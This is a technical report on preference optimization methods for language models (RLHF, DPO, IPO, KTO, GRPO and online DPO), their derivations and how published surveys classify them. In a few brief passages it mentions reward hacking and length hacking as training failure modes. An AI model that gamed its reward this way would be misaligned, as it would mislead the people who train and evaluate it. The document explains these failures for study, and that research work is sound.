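# How preference optimization methods for language models are classified, and which classifications predict behaviour

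## Preference optimization and why its methods are classified

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which responses are better. A language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training on a large part of the internet makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering questions well or declining dangerous requests. Writing ideal answers by hand is slow, and nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. Preference optimization uses those choices to adjust the model's probabilities.

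### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older design is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimization. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. Further training starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, from which the trained model should not drift too far.

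For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers trained the reward model, a separate network, on pairs from about 33,000 prompts to give any response a single number, higher for responses that the contractors would probably prefer. The labels were noisy, since contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

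Policy optimization needs no further human labels. The model writes responses to prompts (about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model under training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

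### From choices to rewards

Fitting a reward model to pairs requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training the reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the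 same amount to both rewards doesn't change either.

The assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of rewards can reproduce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both such cycles and systematic differences between annotators as ways that real preferences depart from the model.

With a reward in hand, policy optimization looks for the policy that maximizes

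$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the KL-regularized objective. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\left[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it learned from, so optimizing its score without restraint can push the policy towards responses for which the score is unreliable. The penalty also preserves variety, whereas maximizing reward alone would tend towards one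 high-scoring answer.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues then introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its derivation takes four steps.

Start by solving the objective on paper. Write the KL divergence as an average over the policy's responses, flip the sign and divide by $\beta$. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing

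$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

for each prompt. The right side looks like a KL divergence between the policy and whatever stands in the denominator. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the solution would be to set the policy equal to the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator is no probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, repairs this:

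$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Normalizing adds a term $-\log Z(x)$ to the objective, but that term does not depend on the policy, so the minimum stays at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with every response's probability reweighted by its reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model.

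As a recipe this is close to useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and no one can compute it for text of any length. So the second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, and it cancels. The resulting preference probability depends only on quantities that a language model can compute for a given response.

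Last, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ is a response's score, and the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the name direct alignment algorithms for methods like this one, which train on preference data with an ordinary supervised loss.

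The derivation equates DPO and RLHF only at the optimum, and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi stress that nothing in the DPO loss enforces the KL constraint during training, whereas RLHF applies the KL penalty at every update.

### A worked example

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually a large negative number. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, in one preference pair, the chosen response has log-probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, while the rejected response has −45 and −44.

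- Chosen score: 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2
- Rejected score: 0.1 × (−45 + 44) = −0.1
- Margin: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3
- Loss: −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy now gives the chosen response a 57% chance of being preferred, up from 50%. The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get weights above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text can degenerate.

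The loss depends only on the margin. If the policy had assigned −43 to the chosen response and −48 to the rejected one, the scores would be −0.1 and −0.4 and the loss would again be 0.55, even though the chosen response would be less likely than before training. Lambert warns of this in *Lecture 6*.

### PPO, GRPO, KTO and online DPO

Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy and compares each reward with the one predicted by a separate network, the value model. It raises the response's probability if the reward is higher than predicted and lowers it if the reward is lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update. An RLHF run with PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, reference, reward and value), and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*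 (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a motive for DPO.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value model. Wang and colleagues associate it with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and no human preference is involved. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

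Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the loss on prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO's reference point is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss decreases as the log-ratios of good responses rise above that point and those of bad responses fall below it.

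Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with pairs created during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a second language model selects the better one, and the policy trains on the resulting pair. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the same procedure can use other pairwise losses.

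### What a classification is for

Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. DPO was far easier to run, and by that autumn open models trained with it had prompted a lot of new research. Researchers proposed many variants, often changing one line of the loss and giving the result a new name.

A good classification scheme can reveal that two methods with different names and derivations have the same loss. It can also help someone choose a method. For example, a company that has logged thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks has the data for KTO but not the paired responses that DPO needs. The most ambitious use is to predict from a method's place in the scheme what is likely to go wrong with the trained model. Raheja and Pochhi claim that their three axes (the preference model, the form of regularization and the source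 of the data) allow this.

Forecasts of this kind need checking. In the introduction to their survey, Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's answers, to KL penalties that are too strong. A later theorem in the survey derives collapse onto a single response from having no KL penalty. They may mean two different phenomena, but a practitioner deciding whether to raise or lower $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, gets opposite advice from the two passages.

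A classification axis can be considered informative if changing a method's position on it, with all else fixed, changes the trained model in a predictable way.

Holding all else fixed is difficult. Going from DPO to online DPO changes where the responses come from, but it also changes the source of the judgements if humans labelled the fixed dataset and a language model judges the online responses. Comparisons between whole classes of methods are even harder to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues defined a class of "human-aware losses", roughly those that value a response's log-ratio relative to a reference point, and compared two methods inside the class (DPO and an offline variant of PPO) with two outside it. The methods inside the class did as well or better at every model size, but the gap was significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. The four methods also differ in many ways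 besides class membership, and the researchers themselves call the question difficult to answer.

The KTO paper also contains a cleaner comparison. It trains one model on one dataset separately with several losses, then measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
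| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with a concave value function, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |

The altered KTO still trains on single labelled responses and differs from KTO only in the shape of its value function, yet it scores close to DPO on both tests. On this evidence, most of KTO's advantage came from the shape of the function. Comparing only the DPO and KTO rows along a paired/unpaired axis would have wrongly attributed it to the switch from pairs to single responses. The evidence is thin, with only one score per setting for one model, and it does not establish that the same change of shape would help elsewhere. This is why the word "foreseeable" matters. If a change raises scores on one dataset and lowers them on another, and nobody can tell beforehand which will happen, the axis is useless for prediction, however large the differences are.

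An axis that fails this test can still be worth including in a catalogue. For example, a team that has only unpaired labels needs to know which methods accept them, even if the trained models are similar.

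## Choosing the axes: how published surveys divide the methods

Papers commonly sort preference optimization methods into two groups. One group is built around RLHF with PPO, which uses reinforcement learning, a separate reward model and responses sampled during training. The other is built around DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset with a supervised loss and no reward model. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (2024) follows this division, as does *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which classes PPO as "reward-model-based" and DPO and KTO as "reward-model-free".

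Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, object that the split puts a barrier between two bodies of work with a common core. It also treats three separate properties as one: whether a method uses reinforcement learning, whether it has a reward model, and whether new responses arrive during training. PPO and DPO, as first published, differ on all three, but other methods mix them:

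- Online DPO has a supervised loss and fresh responses.
- GRPO, when a program checks the answers, is reinforcement learning without a learned reward model.
- RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback") avoids reinforcement learning but still needs a reward model to rank its responses, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.
- The offline variant of PPO that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested trains on a fixed dataset.

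If a model trained with PPO beats one trained with DPO, the two-group scheme can't tell anyone which of the three differences was responsible.

### One gradient for both groups

To show that reinforcement learning and supervised methods are close relatives, Gao and colleagues borrow a formula from the paper in which Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO. With this report's symbols for prompt and response, the update to the policy's parameters is

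$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\delta(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the prompts and responses, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The gradient at the end is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable. The gradient coefficient $\delta$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative $\delta$ makes the token less probable. The coefficients below omit constant factors, PPO's clipping rule and the KL term.

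- Supervised fine-tuning: 1 for every token.
- Rejection sampling, which imitates only the best of several sampled responses: 1 for a response it keeps, 0 for one it discards.
- PPO: roughly the reward minus the value model's prediction.
- GRPO: the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- DPO: $\beta\,|y|\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ for the chosen response and the same expression with a minus sign for the rejected one. The factor $|y|$ is there because DPO adds up token log-probabilities and does not average them.

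In the worked example of the previous section, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the margin was 0.3. After the lengths cancel, each token of the chosen response gets a weight of about +0.043 and each token of the rejected response about −0.043.

In GRPO, a response's coefficient depends on the rest of its group. If one of four responses to a mathematics problem is correct (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets a coefficient of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct response would get only 0.58.

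Gao and colleagues classify algorithms by the number of responses needed to compute the coefficient. Under this scheme, KTO and PPO are pointwise, DPO is pairwise and GRPO is listwise. They concede in an appendix that GRPO is pointwise if classified by its loss, because each response contributes to the loss separately once the coefficients are known.

Any loss that depends on the policy only through the probabilities of the tokens in its training responses has a gradient that fits the shared formula. This follows from the chain rule, because $\delta$ can contain all the other factors. A method is therefore almost guaranteed to fit, and we can't infer from this how the trained model will behave.

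Separating $\mathcal{D}$ from $\delta$ is useful because it allows comparisons between methods that differ in only one of them. DPO and online DPO use the same rule for the coefficient but get their responses from different sources. DPO and IPO (identity preference optimization, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one) can train on the same pairs and differ only in the coefficient.

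### The schemes side by side

Gao and colleagues derive four elements from this argument: model, data, feedback and algorithm. The model has no separate chapter, so in practice there are three. In this scheme, whether training is online depends on the data and feedback, and the same algorithm can run online or offline.

In *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) labelled 33 methods on 13 criteria, grouped under four topics. They have since rewritten and retitled the work as a survey of reinforcement learning for post-training, and the previous section drew on that version. It compares methods by prompt sampling, response sampling and gradient coefficient, so the 13 criteria are no longer the survey's current scheme. The new axes are close to the separation of $\mathcal{D}$ from $\delta$, with $\mathcal{D}$ split into prompts and responses.

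The survey by Liu and colleagues and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cover only DPO and its descendants. Raheja and Pochhi's three-axis scheme has a wider scope, as does *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and starts from the kind of feedback people give.

| Survey and version | Top-level division | Reason for it |
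|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, October 2024 | Model, data, feedback, algorithm | Reinforcement learning and supervised methods share a gradient form |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2024 | Reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning, optimization | Sort individual papers into distinct topics |
| The same survey, current version | Prompt sampling, response sampling, gradient coefficient | Treat all training stages as cases of one policy gradient |
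| Xiao and colleagues, third version, July 2025 | Six research questions: implicit reward, KL penalty and reference model, feedback, online DPO, reward hacking, alignment tax | Show what is unresolved about DPO |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2025 | Data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism, model property | Follow the components of the DPO loss |
| Raheja and Pochhi, January 2026 | Preference model, regularization, data distribution | Predict failures and guide the choice of method |
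| *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, August 2026 | Ordinal, cardinal or linguistic feedback, then with or without a reward model | Expose mismatches between data collection, training and evaluation |

Liu and colleagues criticize three earlier classifications. They find Gao and colleagues' scheme too coarse, and they say Wang and colleagues' topics overlap because reinforcement learning is itself a form of optimization. They also say the research questions in Xiao and colleagues' survey separate methods that belong together.

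Their own scheme has a similar weakness. Three of the four dimensions correspond to something in the DPO loss: the dataset, the way the policy trains on it, and the reference model that restrains the policy. The fourth, "model property", covers traits of the trained model, such as a tendency towards long answers, which are not terms in the loss. Xiao and colleagues also mix causes and effects, because the KL penalty is a design choice while reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) and the alignment tax (a loss of ability on other tasks) are results. A heading like "reward hacking" helps readers find papers about that problem, but it can't help predict reward hacking, because methods are placed under it when someone has already connected them with the problem.

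### Where online DPO and GRPO end up

Online DPO and GRPO are hard to place in schemes based on the contrast between PPO and DPO. In the table below, "inferred" marks a placement that follows from a survey's definitions or from its treatment of a similar method.

| Scheme | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Pairwise algorithm, online feedback, on-policy data | Listwise by coefficient, pointwise by loss |
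| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | On-policy and online (inferred) | On-policy and offline (inferred) |
| The same survey, current version | DPO's coefficient with newly sampled responses (inferred) | One of the main families, beside PPO |
| Xiao and colleagues | A research question of its own | No box, since the scheme covers only DPO |
| Liu and colleagues | Learning framework | No box; background on RLHF only |
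| Raheja and Pochhi | Hybrid, like iterative DPO (inferred) | Bradley-Terry, "group relative", online |
| *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* | Reward-model-based if a reward model picks the pairs (inferred) | Depends on what supplies the reward (inferred) |

The surveys conflict most over the word "offline". Wang and colleagues label InstructGPT on-policy and offline, while Gao and colleagues, and Raheja and Pochhi, count RLHF as online. They all agree that during training the policy generated new responses and a fixed reward model scored them. Wang and colleagues reserve "online" for methods that go beyond the collected dataset by getting new human labels or by having the language model judge its own output. They presumably chose "offline" for InstructGPT because the contractors had finished ranking before policy optimization began. They also label RLOO on-policy and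 offline. GRPO's place in the table is based on those labels, because RLOO and GRPO are both reinforcement learning methods that need no value model.

Of the 33 methods that Wang and colleagues classify, 20 are off-policy and offline, six are on-policy and offline, four are off-policy and online, and three have a hybrid label on one of the two axes. Oddly, none is both on-policy and online, although online DPO belongs in that category and Gao and colleagues describe it as the typical form of online training. Raheja and Pochhi go further and use "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms. A label copied from one of these surveys into another can therefore reverse its meaning, and the label that Wang and colleagues give InstructGPT would be a contradiction in Raheja and Pochhi's scheme.

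Surveys also apply the label "reinforcement learning" inconsistently. Xiao and colleagues introduce DPO as an alternative that doesn't use reinforcement learning, whereas the current version of Wang and colleagues' survey counts DPO among the methods based on it.

The table's entries for GRPO also have problems. Raheja and Pochhi list Bradley-Terry as its preference model, but when a program marks answers right or wrong, there are no preferences for Bradley-Terry to describe. They list "group relative" as its form of regularization, which they define as how a method controls deviation from the reference model. Comparing a response with its group's average doesn't control that deviation, and would work the same way without a reference model. The table also records that GRPO needs a reference model, but doesn't name the penalty that uses it.

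The GRPO entry in Liu and colleagues' taxonomy is for a different method with the same abbreviation. That method minimizes the loss of the worst-off group of people in the preference data, and the taxonomy lists it under data strategy.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* can put the same loss in different categories, depending on whether training uses a reward model. DPO on a stored dataset is reward-model-free, but it becomes reward-model-based if a reward model labels new pairs between rounds. GRPO likewise moves from reward-model-based to reward-model-free when a program replaces the reward model. It is unclear where online DPO belongs if the judge is a general-purpose language model not trained as a reward model.

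### What "orthogonal" could mean

Raheja and Pochhi call their three axes orthogonal. In geometry, orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the others. Applied to training methods, the word could have at least three meanings, and the scheme has problems under each.

One possible meaning is that any value on one axis can be combined with any value on another. In their introduction, Raheja and Pochhi list four preference models (Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce for rankings, prospect-theoretic and game-theoretic), four forms of regularization (explicit KL, implicit KL, reference-free and f-divergences) and three data settings (online, offline and hybrid), which makes 48 combinations. Their table of methods has seven rows, and three of them (IPO, ORPO and GRPO) need values that are not on the lists. The forms of regularization also overlap, because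 f-divergences are a family of distance measures that includes KL.

IPO causes the most direct difficulty. Its loss is lowest when the margin equals a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Raheja and Pochhi record this single difference on two axes, as a "squared margin" preference model and as "implicit + margin" regularization. The change from DPO to IPO therefore can't be made on one axis without the other.

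The border between those two axes is not fixed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economics and psychology of choice, where both axes can be used to model why a person facing the same options does not always choose the same one. In a random utility model, noise disturbs the person's valuation of each option, and Gumbel noise gives Bradley-Terry. In a perturbed utility model, a penalty lowers the person's utility when they depart from a default pattern of choices. If that penalty is a KL divergence, the solution has the same form as the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO. The KL penalty that Raheja and Pochhi classify as regularization is therefore part of the model of how people choose in this account.

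"Orthogonal" could also mean uncorrelated, so that a method's place on one axis doesn't help predict its place on another. In the seven-row table, two of the axes are perfectly correlated, since the two methods with a policy-gradient loss, PPO and GRPO, are online and the other five are offline. The table therefore repeats the old two-group split, even though the scheme nominally has three independent axes. It omits online DPO, which would have broken the pattern.

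The most important meaning for prediction is the absence of interaction, where a change on one axis has the same effect whatever the method's position on the others. Raheja and Pochhi can't intend this, because they trace failures to combinations. They say length hacking (a drift towards long answers because the reward favours them) arises when a biased reward model is combined with weak regularization. They may well be right, but then the effect of weakening regularization depends on the reward model, and neither coordinate predicts much alone. The scheme also has no coordinate for the bias of a particular reward model, so two teams could run the same method, with the same position on all three axes, and only one of them would get length hacking.

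The complex-feedback survey uses "orthogonal" in a weaker sense. It calls the source of feedback, its granularity and its interaction structure (one turn or several) orthogonal to its form because the same form can occur with different values of each. For example, a thumbs-up can come from a person or a program.

Free combination can be checked case by case, without any experiment:

| Combination | Status | Example or reason |
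|---|---|---|
| Pairwise supervised loss, fresh responses | Exists | Online DPO |
| Supervised ranking loss, separate reward model | Exists | RRHF |
| Reinforcement learning, no learned reward model | Exists | GRPO with a program that checks answers |
| Reinforcement learning loss, fixed dataset | Exists | The offline variant of PPO |
| Live feedback on responses from another model | Rare | Gao and colleagues found few instances |
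| KTO's loss, fresh responses | Possible, but missing from Raheja and Pochhi's table | A judge could label each new response good or bad |
| DPO's loss, unpaired responses | Impossible | The margin needs two responses to one prompt |
| Group comparison, one response per prompt | Impossible | The reward equals the group's average, so nothing remains to learn from |
| KL penalty towards a reference model, no reference model | Impossible | There is nothing to measure the divergence from |
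| On-policy training throughout, fixed dataset | Impossible | After the first update the policy has changed and the responses have not |

Grids with one column per axis can contain impossible rows. Wang and colleagues sensibly leave the pair-or-list cell blank for KTO, which uses single responses. But they list RLOO and SLiC-HF, an early pairwise method, as both free of a reference model and regularized by KL divergence. For SLiC-HF at least, the KL label looks like a mistake, because the loss that Liu and colleagues print for it has only a ranking term and a term that imitates good responses, with no reference model or KL term.

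The last row also limits what an experiment can show. An experiment can't compare on-policy with off-policy training on a fixed dataset, because staying on-policy requires new responses after every update. The form of the loss is easier to isolate. An experiment could train one model with DPO's loss and another with IPO's on the same stored pairs, then train two more with the same losses on pairs that the current policy generates. Comparing the four models would show whether the effect of the loss depends on where the responses come from.

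## Writing pairwise losses as one function of the margin

DPO and IPO both end by turning a pair's margin into a loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote that last step as an interchangeable function $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the margin as in DPO, including the factor $\beta$. The family is called generalized preference optimization (GPO), and the choice of $f$ determines the method.

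The idea comes from binary classification, the task of predicting which of two labels an example has. Fitting a reward model is one such task, in which the example is a pair of responses, the label records which one the judge preferred, and the difference between the rewards is the prediction. The simplest loss is 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it, and statisticians have devised many smoother replacements. Tang and colleagues take such a replacement and substitute the policy's margin for the reward difference. Three of their six examples give known methods, and the other three had no counterpart in preference optimization at the time.

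| Loss | $f(z)$ | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | SLiC |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | New |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-z)^2$ | New |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | New |

The hinge row omits the supervised term of the original SLiC-HF, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and adds a reference model that the SLiC-HF loss discussed in the previous section lacks. They also describe the whole family as convex, but the Savage loss isn't. A convex function that is bounded over the whole number line must be constant, and the Savage loss varies while staying between 0 and 1.

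Tang and colleagues also require $f$ to slope downwards at zero. The margin is 0 when training starts, so a downward slope makes the first update raise it. If $f$ is smooth and convex, the condition also guarantees that a predictor that can assign each pair its own number will have the right sign when the loss is minimised, with a positive number wherever most judges prefer the first response.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for the logistic loss that also holds when the loss is above its minimum. If the average loss is $\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible value, accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. Accuracy here is how often training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to that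 of the other response. It doesn't measure the quality of the text the model generates.

### How the slope weights a pair

The slope of $f$ at a pair's margin determines how much weight the pair gets in the next update. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ in DPO's gradient coefficient is the negative of the logistic loss's slope, and any other loss in the family has $-f'(z)$ in its place. The update widens the margin if the slope is negative and narrows it if the slope is positive.

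| Loss | Slope at $z=-3$ | at 0 | at 0.5 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | −8 | −2 | −1 | +4 |
| Exponential | −20.1 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | −8 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Savage | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.004 |

Comparing slopes along a row is more meaningful than comparing them down a column, because multiplying a loss by a constant scales all its slopes without moving its minimum.

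At margins of 0 and 0.5, all six losses act to widen the margin. At a margin of 3, DPO still widens it, but with a gradient only a tenth as large as at 0, while SLiC has zero gradient. IPO narrows the margin at that point, with a gradient twice as large as at 0.

In the −3 column, the policy orders the pair badly wrong, which may mean that the label is a mistake. The exponential loss gives such a pair 20 times its starting weight, while the Savage loss gives it about a third of that starting weight. Tang and colleagues note that the Savage loss has proved robust to outliers in classification.

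### Unanimous preferences and the tail

If a share $p$ of judges prefers the first response of a pair, the average loss on that pair is $p f(z) + (1-p) f(-z)$, where $z$ is the margin. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives the margin to which training would converge if other pairs had no effect on it.

| Loss | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.99$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 1.39 | 4.60 | No finite margin |
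| Exponential | 0.69 | 2.30 | No finite margin |
| Squared | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.60 | 0.98 | Anything from 1 up |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | Anything from 1 up |

The last column matters most in practice. In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, even if judges as a whole are divided. Even with three labels per pair, if 80% of judges prefer one response, all three labels will favour it about half the time.

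*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2023) proposed IPO because of this problem. The paper illustrates it with a bandit, a toy problem with no prompt in which the policy chooses among a few fixed responses. When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and every judge prefers the first, DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100%, however strong the regularization. IPO's optimum gives it $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, where $\tau$ is the regularization coefficient. That is 51% at $\tau=10$, 62% at $\tau=1$ and 99.3% at $\tau=0.1$.

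Azar and colleagues trained policies on three responses, A, B and C, with one label for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. In ten runs of 18,000 updates each, DPO converged to always choosing A at every value of $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when $\tau$ was large. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with all six losses. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to A even at $\beta=1$, while the other three kept A's probability closer to the reference.

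The tail of $f$, meaning its shape at large margins, explains the split. The slopes of the first three losses shrink but never reach zero, so with unanimous labels every update widens the margin a little more. The slopes of the other three reach zero at a margin of 1, and the squared loss then turns upwards. (Tang and colleagues print the condition for this second group as a slope of at most zero, which must be a misprint for at least zero.)

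A policy with a finite margin can still be far from the reference model, because the margin includes the factor $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. In the two-response problem, the policy would choose the first response 99.995% of the time, which is practically deterministic. IPO makes $\beta$ effective again, but $\beta$ must still be large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model.

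Published versions of IPO also scale this target differently. Tang and colleagues' $\beta$ is twice Azar and colleagues' $\tau$, and some later papers write the loss as $(z-\tfrac12)^2$, which halves the target at the same $\beta$. Copying $\beta=0.1$ from one of those papers into Tang and colleagues' formula raises the target ratio from about 150 to about 22,000.

RLHF with a separate reward model uses the same logistic loss on the same labels, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues think it avoids the problem because the reward model fits the labels imperfectly. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but a regularized network returns finite ones, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

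### What equal optima guarantee

Tang and colleagues' first theorem extends the derivation of DPO to the whole family. They prove that, for any choice of $f$, minimizing the GPO loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model by minimizing the average of $f(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ and then finding the policy that best trades off this reward against the KL penalty. This holds because any reward function equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi$ is the best policy for that reward, so searching over rewards is equivalent to searching over policies.

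DPO and IPO generally have different optima because each $f$ produces its own reward. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant. The squared loss produces a reward that increases linearly with a response's average win rate against the other responses in the data, without any assumption about preferences.

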